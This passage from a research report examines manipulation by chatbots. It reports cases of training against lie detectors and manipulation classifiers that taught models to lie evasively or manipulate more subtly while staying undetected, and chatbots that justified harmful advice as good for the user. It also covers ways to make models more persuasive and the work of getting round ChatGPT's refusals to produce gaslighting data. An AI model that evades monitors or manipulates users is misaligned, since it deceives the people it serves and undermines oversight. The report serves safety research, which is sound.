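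Filtering fell short for another reason in the therapy and politics settings. GPT-4o-mini recognized harm well there, and the conversations that passed its filter were much milder than the chatbot's usual output, but the chatbot still learned to produce openly harmful replies. It apparently learned from borderline examples that encouragement was rewarded, and then took the encouragement further than the examples did.

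In those settings the harm was not hidden. GPT-4o-mini was vetoing a large share of the new conversations, which could have revealed it. A developer who filters this way should therefore track the share of conversations the filter rejects. A rising share is a good reason to stop training. A falling share could mean either that the chatbot is improving or that it has found something like the weather question.

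### Tests that missed the harm

Williams and colleagues then tested the chatbots they had trained without vetoes on published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language. The scores often barely changed, even for chatbots trained entirely on users who rewarded harm. When 2% of the users in training were susceptible, the therapy chatbot's scores were no different from the original model's. That makes sense, because the benchmark prompts don't resemble the users the chatbot had learned to target.

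Mixing standard safety data into the training made the tests more misleading. In the therapy setting, the safety data improved the chatbot's benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. A judge model could still spot the overt behaviour in conversations like those used in training, but only the developer has those conversations, so an outside auditor would have to guess which users to imitate.

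Checking the chatbot's written reasoning was not a dependable way to catch manipulation either. When the researchers had the therapy chatbot reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. A monitor that looked only for hostile plans would have found very few, though a monitor could look for a willingness to mislead users for their supposed benefit, which the reasoning often showed.

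The experiments used simulated users in fairly artificial situations. The booking tool always failed, and users in the advice setting had a good experience whenever they did the risky thing. The results show that filtering can push a chatbot towards subtler manipulation, but not how often this would happen in a real product.

### Training against a lie detector

A clear definition of a behaviour makes it easier to tell whether training has removed the behaviour or hidden it. Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied lies in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, defining them as responses that contradict facts given earlier in the conversation. They built a dataset of 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive response. In one example, an app's assistant has a log entry showing that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial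 officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful response reports the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the data to train a lie detector that reads the model's internal activity. They then simulated raters who would prefer a lie to the truth unless the detector flagged it, in which case an expert would review it and nearly always reject it. An undetected lie had a reward of 2, a truthful response 1 and a detected lie −1. With these values, the simulated raters prefer an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time and a detected lie about 12% of the time. (The 2025 paper gives 5% for detected lies, but its own formula gives 12%.)

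These preferences trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two ways. The on-policy method, GRPO, first trains a reward model on the preferences, then has the language model write several responses to each question and reinforces those that score well. The off-policy method, DPO, learns directly from the fixed pairs. GPT-4o, which had agreed with human judgements on 91% of examples, decided which of the finished model's responses were lies. Three of the runs give an idea of the range:

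| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Lies among the finished model's responses |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 95% | 8% |
| On-policy | 57% | 93% |
| Off-policy | 82% | 15% |

The original model lied in about 22% of its responses, so two of these runs made it more honest. Across all the on-policy runs, the model's lying rate jumped to over 85% when the detector caught fewer than about 70 to 75% of lies. Off-policy training kept it below 25% at realistic detection rates.

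The strength of the KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. At a detection rate of about 70%, models trained with a weak penalty told undetected lies about 90% of the time, while a strong penalty reduced lying towards zero. At a detection rate of about 90%, the strength of the penalty made much less difference.

The models that evaded the detector mostly did so by changing how they lied. In one test question, an AI-run virtual museum has invented a company's environmental record, and a visitor asks whether anyone has independently verified it. The detector assigned a probability close to 1 that a plain "yes" was a lie. One of the trained models answered instead that the exhibit drew on public reports and that no independent verification was needed, and the detector assigned that answer a probability of 0.0006.

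The detector still had some value after the model learned to evade it. In the run with 93% lies, nearly all the responses scored below the cut-off used in training, but many scored well above truthful responses. A lower cut-off would have caught many of them but also raised more false alarms. So a developer who has trained against a detector can still learn something from its raw scores if they can compare them with scores from known honest responses.

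### When lying pays

The rewards in this experiment make it possible to calculate when lying should pay. If the detector catches a share t of all lies, a lie earns −1 with probability t and 2 with probability 1 − t. Its average reward is

−t + 2(1 − t) = 2 − 3t

A model trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies still lied in 93% of its responses, even though lying earned less reward on average than telling the truth. A truthful response earns 1, while a lie earns an average of 2 − 3t, where t is the detection rate. At a detection rate of 57%, that average is 0.29. Lying earns more than telling the truth only when t is below one third, so by this calculation even a poor detector should be enough to make a model honest.

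The calculation goes wrong because it assumes that the model can't influence whether the detector catches a particular lie. Cundy and Gleave attach the same condition to a similar calculation of their own, which applies only to a model that is unable to fool the detector. A model that writes its own responses can drop the lies that get caught and keep the ones that don't. Suppose that, before training, four out of five lies are flat denials and the rest are evasive answers (the figures are invented):

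| Response | Share of all lies before training | Detection rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat denial | 80% | 95% | −0.85 |
| Evasive answer | 20% | 20% | 1.40 |
| Average lie | 100% | 80% | −0.40 |
| Truth | | | 1.00 |

The evasive answer earns more reward than the truth, even though the detector catches 80% of lies and the average lie earns far less than the truth. On-policy training will therefore favour the evasive answer once the model has sampled it a few times. Honest answers earn the most reward only if the detector catches more than a third of every kind of lie the model can produce, including kinds that were rare in the data used to measure the detector's accuracy.

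A harsher penalty helps if the detector catches the evasive answer at least occasionally. At a 20% detection rate, a detected lie would need a reward below −3 to make the truth more rewarding. At 2%, it would need a reward below −48, and with a penalty that large, a few false alarms could overwhelm everything else the model was supposed to learn.

Off-policy training limits the model's search for lies the detector misses, because the model gets no feedback on its own attempts. High detection rates help even in on-policy training, because the reward model is trained on too few undetected lies to learn what they have in common. Cundy and Gleave also tried a reward model that predicted rewards better because it had learned from the exact rewards. With that reward model, the share of lies was about 25% when the detector caught 88% of them and about 90% when it caught 70%.

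A company that subtracts a manipulation classifier's score directly from the reward gives up some of this protection, because the classifier itself scores every reply, instead of a reward model that has learned only roughly what the classifier misses. Other researchers have found that models trained directly against monitors of their reasoning or internal activity can learn to evade them. However, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) notes that a strong enough KL penalty or a heavy enough weight on the monitor has prevented this in some cases.

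False positives also matter when no expert reviews the flagged replies. Suppose training against a manipulation classifier uses the same rewards, and any flagged reply earns −1, whether honest or manipulative. If the classifier wrongly flags a share f of honest replies, an honest reply earns 1 − 2f on average. With GPT-4 Turbo's error rates on film dialogues, an honest reply would average 0.20 and a manipulative one −0.04. With the MentalMAD-trained model, which catches 90% of manipulation but wrongly flags 47% of innocent dialogues, the averages would be 0.06 for an honest reply and −0.70 for a manipulative one.

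Honest replies earn a higher average reward than manipulative ones with either classifier. But among replies that avoid the classifier's cues, an honest one earns 1 and a manipulative one earns 2. Training would therefore teach a chatbot to avoid the cues whether or not it was being honest. If it could manipulate without them, training would reward that more than an honest reply that also avoided them.

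### Larger models and unfamiliar data

This kind of training could work better or worse on larger models. Lies are easier to detect from a larger model's internal activity, but its reward model can also learn more precisely which lies escape detection. Hollinsworth and colleagues, who include Cundy and Gleave, repeated the on-policy experiment on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and on smaller Qwen models. They adjusted the KL penalty so that models of every size drifted about equally far from their starting behaviour.

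With a detector that caught 99% of lies in labelling, undetected lies fell from 34% of responses for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The trend was reliable for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies and less reliable for weaker ones. The researchers used the same high cut-off to count undetected lies in every finished model, so the 14% may include some lies that the more sensitive training detector would have flagged.

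Part of the improvement came from the larger models already lying less before reinforcement learning. In most experiments, this starting rate and the reward model's preference for undetected lies had similar effects on how much the finished model lied. With weaker detectors, larger reward models had a stronger preference for undetected lies. A large model that was already manipulative might therefore not show the same favourable trend.

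Detectors performed much worse when they were trained on a different kind of data from the task. Hollinsworth and colleagues set detectors to catch 90% of lies and measured how many honest responses they wrongly flagged. A detector trained on the same dataset as the task flagged 0.3% of honest responses for Llama and 1.9% for Qwen. Detectors trained on other datasets flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. When set to a high detection rate, a detector trained on text by other models flagged more than half of the truthful responses written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

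Applying a classifier trained on film dialogues to a chatbot's replies requires a similar transfer. Those detectors use internal activity and manipulation classifiers use text, so the size of the effect may differ. But developers would do well to have people label replies from the chatbot they plan to train, and to have them label new replies as its style changes.

The detectors trained on other data did not lead to many more undetected lies. When experts review whatever the detector flags, false positives mainly cost money. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a cheaper version that rejects every flagged response without review. Lying was about as rare with this version, even in a test where the detector wrongly flagged up to about half of the truthful responses.

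The researchers measured honesty but did not test whether the models had become less capable in other ways. This makes the result less encouraging for manipulation classifiers, which also flag many innocent texts. A chatbot trained against an oversensitive manipulation classifier might stop using guilt trips but also stop warning people about real dangers, and a count of manipulative replies would show only the improvement. In a milder side effect, the smallest Qwen model began nearly every response with "Unfortunately", apparently because truthful responses in this dataset often contain bad news.

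### Where penalties worked

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tested a penalty on sycophancy. They used about 400 labelled examples to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a reward model's internal activity as input, to recognize sycophantic replies. The probe classified 94% of test cases correctly. They then subtracted its score from the reward, as in the penalised objective for manipulation.

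To test the penalty, the researchers had a chatbot comment on 300 poems. The user said she liked the poem, said she disliked it, or gave no opinion. A sycophantic chatbot praises a poem more when the user says she likes it. The chatbot wrote up to 32 comments for each request, and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more comments made the feedback more sycophantic under the ordinary reward, but less sycophantic when the penalty was added.

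GPT-4 compared the tone of the comments, so the evidence of improvement didn't come from the probe that had selected them. Nobody had to decide whether a particular comment was flattering, because the test measured only whether the user's opinion changed what the chatbot told her about the same poem.

Still, the researchers only selected among replies and never trained the chatbot. A model that writes 32 comments might not happen to produce flattery that the probe misses, but one that gets thousands of rounds of feedback could learn to. The experiment shows that the penalty helps under mild optimization pressure, but not whether it would still help during on-policy training.

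When Papadatos and Freedman trained their probe only on questions of opinion, it classified all agreement as sycophantic. They then added factual questions where the user was sometimes right, and labelled agreement with a correct user as non-sycophantic. Manipulation datasets could similarly include non-manipulative examples that evoke fear or guilt, such as honest warnings about real dangers or Mike telling his daughter to return the money she embezzled.

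An earlier success comes from MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark by Pan and colleagues made up of text-based games in which an AI agent earns rewards for reaching goals and can choose between ethical and unethical actions. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) reports that agents trained without ethical guardrails were the best at reaching their goals and also behaved the worst. To counter this, Pan and colleagues tried an "artificial conscience", a separate model that identifies immoral actions and makes them less attractive to the agent.

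*Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) reports that agents with the conscience behaved better in ten categories but worse on deception, betrayal and trespassing. The conscience's training labels are a likely cause, since it can discourage only what it learned to recognize from them. The agents may also have deceived more because more obvious wrongdoing had become less attractive, and the totals alone can't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, an average over all the categories would have hidden an increase in the behaviour closest to manipulation.

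### From lies to manipulation

The reasoning about incentives in lying also applies well to manipulation, and the booking chatbot's switch from lying to steering fits that reasoning. Off-policy training, a KL penalty and high detection rates should therefore help with manipulation too, as long as the starting model isn't manipulative.

The numerical thresholds from the lying experiments don't carry over to manipulation classifiers. Cundy and Gleave's detector could catch about 91% of lies while wrongly flagging about 1% of truthful responses, and no manipulation classifier comes close to that on film dialogues. The experts in the lying experiments were simulated and nearly always preferred the truth. Real experts on manipulation would disagree with each other about many of the flagged replies, as the people who labelled the existing datasets did. All the lies contradicted something in the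 conversation, so the experiments offer little evidence about chatbots that mislead people with true statements.

The weaker ground truth also makes it harder to tell whether training has worked. Cundy and Gleave could check each response against the facts, but a company that trained against a manipulation classifier would probably have to ask a panel of readers. When Chen and colleagues had new readers judge *MentalManip* dialogues, the readers recognized, by majority vote, 62% of the manipulative ones and wrongly flagged 18% of the others.

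Suppose a panel with those error rates reads a chatbot's replies before and after training, and that 40% of the replies were manipulative at the start. The panel would flag about 36% of them. If training cut the real share to 10%, the panel would flag 22.4%. If the real share stayed at 40% but the manipulation became so subtle that the panel recognized only 30% of it, the panel would flag 22.8%. Reliably distinguishing these two results would take something like 100,000 replies or more, and even then the company would have to know exactly how much harder the remaining manipulation had become to spot.

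A test like the one with the poems could avoid this problem. The subscription company could simulate two groups of customers who ask to cancel in the same words, one that would be better off staying and one that would be better off on the free plan. An honest chatbot should give the two groups different advice. If it urges both to keep paying, it is serving the company's interest, whatever its classifier score. Reaching that conclusion doesn't require agreement on whether any sentence is manipulative. The company would have to keep these test cases out of training, though, or the chatbot could learn to recognize them too.

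## Whether the datasets and taxonomies help build more persuasive models

Someone who wants a more persuasive chatbot could reward it for replies that a classifier flags as manipulative, fine-tune it on the labelled examples, or put the list of tactics in its prompt. Any of these might work but make little difference, because the language model has already learned about guilt trips and false urgency from ordinary text, and the developer may also have records of which conversations ended in a sale. The case for restricting the data depends on how much the labels add to what the model and those records already provide.

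### Rewarding what a classifier flags

The worry has a precedent in chemistry. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that researchers took software that normally helps drug designers avoid toxic compounds and had it search for harmful ones. Reversing a manipulation classifier would probably achieve less. A toxicity predictor estimates the harmful property itself, while a manipulation classifier estimates whether readers would call a text manipulative, which is only loosely related to whether the text influences anyone. A toxicity predictor is also very useful to anyone with bad intentions because chemists can't test poisons on people, whereas a persuader can try a message and count who buys.

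*PEPDS* (Mishra, Samad and colleagues, 2022) used tactic classifiers in a chatbot's reward. The chatbot, built on the small language model GPT-2, asked people to donate to Save the Children. The strategy labels came from *Persuasion for Good* (2019), a set of 1,017 conversations in which one person tried to get another to donate. The labels sort persuaders' lines into ten strategies, including appeals to logic, appeals to the charity's credibility and personal stories. *Persuasion for Good* was made for building persuasive systems, not for protecting people from them, but a classifier trained on its labels works in much the same way as one trained on *MentalManip*.

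During training, the chatbot wrote candidate replies for a given point in a conversation, and three classifiers labelled the persuasion strategy, emotion and politeness of each one. A reply received a higher reward if its labels matched those of the reply a human persuader had written at that point. These matches made up 80% of the reward's weight. The rest discouraged repetition and encouraged wording close to the human's. The chatbot therefore learned to imitate the persuader's strategy, emotion and politeness, whether or not that persuader had got a donation.

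Three employees of the research group then evaluated 40 dialogues. The finished system had a donation rate of 0.67, compared with 0.61 and 0.50 for two earlier chatbots. If each chatbot had 40 dialogues, the system led the better of the two by only two or three dialogues. Part of that lead came from a separate model that rewrote unsympathetic replies. Without that model, the rate was 0.64.

Mishra and colleagues also trained versions with some of the classifier rewards switched off, but they compared these versions only on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, so the experiment can't show that the classifiers made the chatbot more persuasive. They also didn't report whether the chatbot's claims about the charity were true.

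*Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) describes a more recent charity chatbot that still includes a strategy classifier, but applies it to the user's replies. The classifier labels each reply, for example as a negative reaction or as agreement to donate, before the chatbot answers. Knowing how the listener is reacting probably helps a persuader more than knowing which tactic it has just used.

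### Rewarding belief change instead

Developers can make a model more persuasive without tactic labels by rewarding replies that persuade. *Artificial Influence* (2023) pointed out that an AI system could draft many replies and send the most persuasive one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot that argued for one side, and rated it again. Every persuasive chatbot shifted people's views more than having no persuasive conversation did. The effects below are in percentage points.

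The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict, at each turn, how far the person's belief would move. Other models then wrote at least 12 possible replies per turn, and the participant saw the one predicted to move their belief the most. The trained GPT-4o is a reward model, but the researchers used it only to choose among replies, not to train the chatbot further. They also fine-tuned some open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations.

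| What the researchers compared | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama models with and without the reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Llama models with and without fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.26 | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 and from August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

The reward model helped weak models most. It raised the persuasive effect of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. On models that companies such as OpenAI and xAI had already trained extensively, the average gain was only 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. Uniform replies would also limit anyone who used a manipulation classifier to pick among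 them.

These gains may understate what a reward model can do. The researchers chose only among replies written under the same strategy prompt, and they think choosing across prompts would work better. Training a chatbot on the predictions might produce even larger gains, since it could learn to write replies it would rarely have produced before.

Even so, the largest difference in the table came from an ordinary product update to GPT-4o. The two versions were released seven months apart and were about the same size, and OpenAI had not published what it changed between them. The update increased persuasiveness more than adding a reward model did for any model in the study, but it also made GPT-4o less accurate.

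Collecting data on success is expensive but feasible. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so 56,283 of them would take about 8,400 hours, or roughly £100,000 at £12 an hour, excluding time spent on the surveys. The subscription company wouldn't need to pay for this data, because its own records show which customers stayed after talking to the chatbot. A scammer also knows who sent money. Tactic labels would be most useful to somebody who has neither customers nor a research budget, but no published experiment tests how much more persuasive the labels would make that person's chatbot.

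### Training on the examples

Imitating successful conversations hardly made the Llama models more persuasive, even though the researchers had picked those conversations for their effect on real people. In *MentalManip*, a screenwriter decided whether the manipulation worked, so copying its dialogues probably wouldn't make a model much more persuasive.

Fine-tuning could still do harm by making a model more willing to manipulate. In *Can a Large Language Model be a Gaslighter?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied gaslighting, or leading people to doubt their own judgement or memory. They had ChatGPT write 2,000 conversations in which a psychologist undermines a patient, based on three kinds of gaslighting that a philosopher had described. ChatGPT also wrote a safe version of each conversation, replacing the psychologist's harmful replies with supportive ones.

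The researchers fine-tuned three open models of about 7 billion parameters, Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral, on the harmful conversations. They gave each model unfinished gaslighting conversations that weren't in its fine-tuning data, and GPT-4 scored its next reply on eight measures from 0 to 5, such as how supportive it was and how likely it was to cause self-doubt. With every measure arranged so that higher is safer, scores fell by 27% for Vicuna, 29% for Llama 2 and 32% for Mistral.

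The change was hard to detect with common helpfulness and safety tests, so an auditor who ran only those tests could have approved all three models. Vicuna scored 6.1 on a general helpfulness test before the training and between 6.1 and 6.2 afterwards. On 200 dangerous questions of the kind safety tests often use, Llama 2 gave almost no harmful answers before or after the training, Mistral became somewhat safer, and Vicuna became slightly less safe.

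It is less clear whether this counts against releasing the data, because ChatGPT wrote every conversation, so a language model could already produce such examples. But Li and colleagues had to work around ChatGPT's refusals to get them, and anyone who uses their dataset can skip that work. Li and colleagues didn't compare the dataset with other harmful text, so their results don't show whether the models needed examples of gaslighting in particular or would have become nearly as unpleasant after training on any rude conversations.

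The scores also measure how manipulative the replies looked to GPT-4. No real or simulated patient responded to the replies, so the scores aren't evidence that the models had become better at changing anyone's mind. Two people who rated 248 of the replies ranked them fairly similarly to GPT-4, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.81, so human readers could probably see the loss of safety too.

Li and colleagues used the same data for safety training, in three versions. The improvements below are averages over the three models, worked out from the published scores.

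| Safety training | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Supportive replies in safe conversations | 7% |
| Supportive replies in conversations that had contained gaslighting | 14% |
| The same, plus training to prefer supportive replies to gaslighting ones | 16% |

So the harmful examples accounted for more than half of the protection. Part of their advantage may come from the test, which also started from gaslighting conversations and so resembled the second and third kinds of training. The safety training lowered Vicuna's helpfulness score by 1% to 3%. The improvements were small compared with the 27% to 32% falls, but the original models already averaged 3.8 to 4.3 out of 5 and had little room to rise.

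Publishing only the safe half of such a dataset would therefore remove much of its benefit to developers, while a determined attacker could use a language model to recreate the other half. This argument against withholding half is weaker for datasets of real victims' conversations, which are harder to recreate and might contain tactics that a model wouldn't generate.

### Putting the list in a prompt

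A taxonomy is the easiest of the protective resources to misuse, because its techniques can be put in a prompt without any training. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight prompts in their 2025 experiments. In one, they asked the model only to be persuasive. In others, they named a strategy from research on persuasion, such as storytelling, moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) or deep canvassing (getting people to talk about their experiences before making a case). In another, they asked for facts and evidence.

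Prompting the model to use facts worked best. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain request to persuade. The next-best strategy gained about 1.4 points over the plain request, while moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than it. A named strategy may make the model less persuasive if it displaces evidence the model would otherwise have included.

Facts here are claims that someone could check, whether or not they are true. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation under the information prompt and fewer than 10 under the others. Under the information prompt, the share of claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

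False claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, though. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make things up, it made slightly more inaccurate claims and was, if anything, a little less persuasive. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly.

The strategies in these prompts are mostly ones that a charity or a campaign might use openly, so the experiment doesn't show how well a list of guilt trips and veiled threats would have worked. The closest comparison is the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, in which adding a list of manipulation strategies to a hidden aim had almost no further effect. Akbulut and colleagues found that instructions to use manipulative cues produced some gains in finance and health, but no significant gain on public policy.

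*MentalManip*'s labels for victims' weaknesses might help a model tailor its approach to the person. In the 2025 experiments, giving the model information about the participant, such as demographics, politics and the reasons for their view, increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average and never by more than 1 point. This information didn't include psychological weaknesses such as low self-esteem, which might help more. But the result gives little support to the idea that persuasion depends mainly on knowing about the person being persuaded.

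### Experts who already know the tactics

If models were held back by not knowing persuasion tactics, people who persuade for a living should have an advantage over them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and on political issues they were prompted only to provide information.

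The models moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, and 5.6 points further than the winners of a persuasion tournament. They beat professional canvassers with about 10,000 career conversations each by 5.9 points. Elite competitive debaters came closest, losing by 4.6 points, although they had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000.

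The human persuaders reported that in about 71% of their conversations, they relied more on stories, the listener's values, or questions and careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones in which they relied mainly on facts. This is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison because the persuaders chose and described their own approach, but it is consistent with the results from the prompts.

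Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool. It showed them how the researchers had prompted the AI, how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have written in their place. The tool gave them much more useful material than a list of labelled tactics would. The debaters wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims, but their effect on listeners rose by only 1 point, with a margin of error from −0.5 to 2.5.

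When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's message length and reply speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. Because the limit changed length and speed together, this result can't separate the effect of the claims from the effect of quick replies. But across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and more closely than the number of accurate claims did.

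Listeners could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. A chatbot that gives people a flood of unreliable facts seems to exploit a weakness in their judgement, so it may well be manipulating them by the definition used here. It could do that without guilt-tripping them, and a fact-checker would have a better chance of catching it than a classifier trained on arguments between film characters.

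The results may not extend to every kind of persuasion. The listeners were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and most of the conversations concerned political opinions. The AI's average effect on the people who answered a follow-up survey fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite an earlier study by their group, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which found that conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to act. Pressure tactics may therefore matter more when the persuader wants a signature or a payment.

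Their own test with real money doesn't settle this. Claude Opus 4.6 and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children each asked people to donate from a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The researchers had told Claude to explain what a donation achieves and hadn't listed any pressure tactics. Yet participants also rated it higher than the canvassers on emotional appeal, making them expect to regret not giving, and building up from small commitments to larger ones. These ratings are impressions, and people who have just given money may rate everything about the request more highly. If the ratings are accurate, Claude used pressure tactics without being given a list of them.

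### The comparison nobody has run

Sabour and colleagues came close to isolating what a list of manipulation tactics adds to a prompt. But they took their list from the psychological literature instead of a detection dataset, and they told even the assistant without the list to look for the user's weaknesses. None of the experiments on rewards or fine-tuning separates the contribution of protective labels from that of the model, or compares the labels with data on persuasive success.

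The set-up with 12 candidate replies could test this fairly easily. One group of participants would see a random reply, a second the reply that a manipulation classifier scored highest, a third the reply with the highest predicted belief change, and a fourth the reply with the best combination of the two scores. If the fourth group's beliefs changed no more than the third's, the labels would not help a persuader who already had data on which replies change beliefs. The difference between the first two groups would show how much the labels help a persuader without such data.

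Shen and colleagues found almost no correlation between detectors' verdicts and belief change, which suggests that this gap would be small. However, a trained classifier could do better when comparing replies that all push belief in the same direction.

A similar experiment on fine-tuning would train one copy of a model on labelled manipulative dialogues and another on the same number of dialogues generated by a capable model. Only the first copy's extra persuasiveness over the second would be a reason not to release the labels. For ethical reasons, researchers would have to measure this with small stakes, where elaborate manipulation is least likely to be worth the effort.

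Labels might be more useful to a persuader who wants to avoid detection and discards any reply that a classifier flags. The most persuasive prompt asked for facts and evidence, and replies full of facts presumably contain few of the listed cues, so this filter might reduce persuasion very little. Someone could use the tens of thousands of conversations from the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues to check how often a manipulation classifier would have flagged the most persuasive replies. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't let its researchers share most of the transcripts from the 2026 experiments, which it funded, partly because transcripts marked with their effect on the listener could be used to train a persuasive model.

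## Whether warnings from classifiers protect people

A manipulation classifier can help developers train and test chatbots, but it could also warn people during a conversation, through a phone app or browser extension. A warning is useful only if people would otherwise miss the manipulation and would act differently once warned. Experiments give some support for both conditions. The problem is that in ordinary conversation, the classifier would probably raise far more false alarms than correct ones.

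### What people notice on their own

For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its answers. They had 179 people in the US use it for writing and planning tasks, and told them the study was about the chatbot's personality. Some participants got no ads, some got unlabelled ads, and some got ads with a small blue "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply.

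Most people who got ads noticed products or brands in the replies, but many didn't recognize them as advertising, and some mistook the product links for references. When the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, people rated it as more credible and helpful with unlabelled ads than without ads. Each group had only about 30 people, so the difference in ratings is uncertain, but the ads didn't put people off.

The "Sponsored" link didn't depend on a classifier, because the system knew which replies contained ads. Even so, about half of the people who got the link didn't notice it, and only a handful clicked on it. Roughly 18 participants asked the chatbot about the advertising instead. One of them complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise, so people can't rely on asking a chatbot about its motives to protect themselves.

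People may not be protected even if they notice a chatbot steering them. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites a shopping experiment in which fewer than one in four people noticed that a chatbot was steering them, and "Sponsored" labels didn't significantly reduce the steering's effect. In another experiment it cites, people who correctly identified the steering still often chose the promoted product.

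A general notice that an AI may be wrong also seems to offer limited protection. Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek (2024), in *Resistance Against Manipulative AI*, ran a quiz in which players could see hints written by a language model. Players knew some hints were misleading but still followed 459 of the 1,373 misleading ones, or 33%. Following a hint was often reasonable, since 62.5% of the hints players asked for were correct. But players who had already picked the right answer switched to a wrong one about 17% of the time after seeing a hint.

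Players at a machine learning conference were not significantly better at resisting misleading hints than visitors to a mathematics event, who were mostly high school students. Only 48 of the 314 games were played at the conference, so a modest advantage could have gone undetected. Players who had seen a larger share of truthful hints were more likely to follow a misleading one, which suggests that a chatbot's honest answers can make its occasional manipulation more effective.

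### Accurate labels reduced a chatbot's influence

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* provides the strongest evidence that warnings can work. In its experiment, 488 people in the US asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they chose from a short list. The chatbot ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and had a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. Each participant sent seven to ten messages.

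For 238 participants, the chat window included DISARM, an interface that labels the chatbot's tactics. After the third reply, a notice that participants couldn't skip warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative and classified the pressure in the latest reply as emotional, cognitive or social. From then on, a small tag marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Participants could click on a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, along with the tactic's name, how it might work on them, and the hidden aim it might serve. A summary showed the share of replies that used a manipulative tactic.

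Participants rated the truth of a related statement before and after the conversation. The table shows how far their ratings moved towards the chatbot's aim and some of their opinions from before they learned that aim.

| Measure | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shift towards the hidden aim (on a scale from 0 to 100) | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Trust that the chatbot had good intentions (1 to 7) | 5.02 | 3.51 |
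| Advice was biased (1 to 7) | 4.30 | 5.55 |
| Plan to act on at least some of the advice (1 to 7) | 4.24 | 3.23 |

Beliefs shifted 78% less with the labels. After adjusting for topic, the difference was about 12 points, with an uncertainty range of 8 to 16, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

People could benefit from the labels without arguing with the chatbot. In the conversations with labels, 40.5% of participants' messages offered no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. Participants who resisted less tended to shift further towards the chatbot's aim, but they may have been easier to persuade in the first place.

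The timing of a warning may matter too. After the conversation, the researchers told everyone about the hidden aim and asked again whether they planned to act on the advice. The group without labels still gave an average rating of 3.63, compared with 2.81 for the group that had seen labels during the conversation. Finding out afterwards evidently didn't undo all of the chatbot's influence.

The experiment can't show which part of DISARM made the difference, because participants got the notice, the tags, the explanations and the summary together. The notice alone might have produced much of the effect by making people suspicious of everything the chatbot wrote. Or the description of the hidden aim might have mattered most, in which case a classifier that only names tactics would help less. Some participants may also have reported a smaller change because they didn't want to admit that a chatbot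 they knew was manipulative had persuaded them.

### The labels came from the chatbot's own plan

Before each reply in DISARM, the chatbot planned which manipulative tactic and hidden aim to use, if any, and the interface turned this plan into labels. This let the researchers test the effect of disclosure without also testing a classifier. Outside the experiment, a warning system would have to recognize manipulation without such a plan, because scammers and companies trying to keep subscribers from cancelling won't supply one.

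Two of the researchers had tried to label 100 replies from the text alone, and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.352 to 0.486. A language model used as a classifier agreed with them at only 0.010 to 0.106, barely better than chance. If DISARM had relied on that classifier, many of its explanations would have been wrong.

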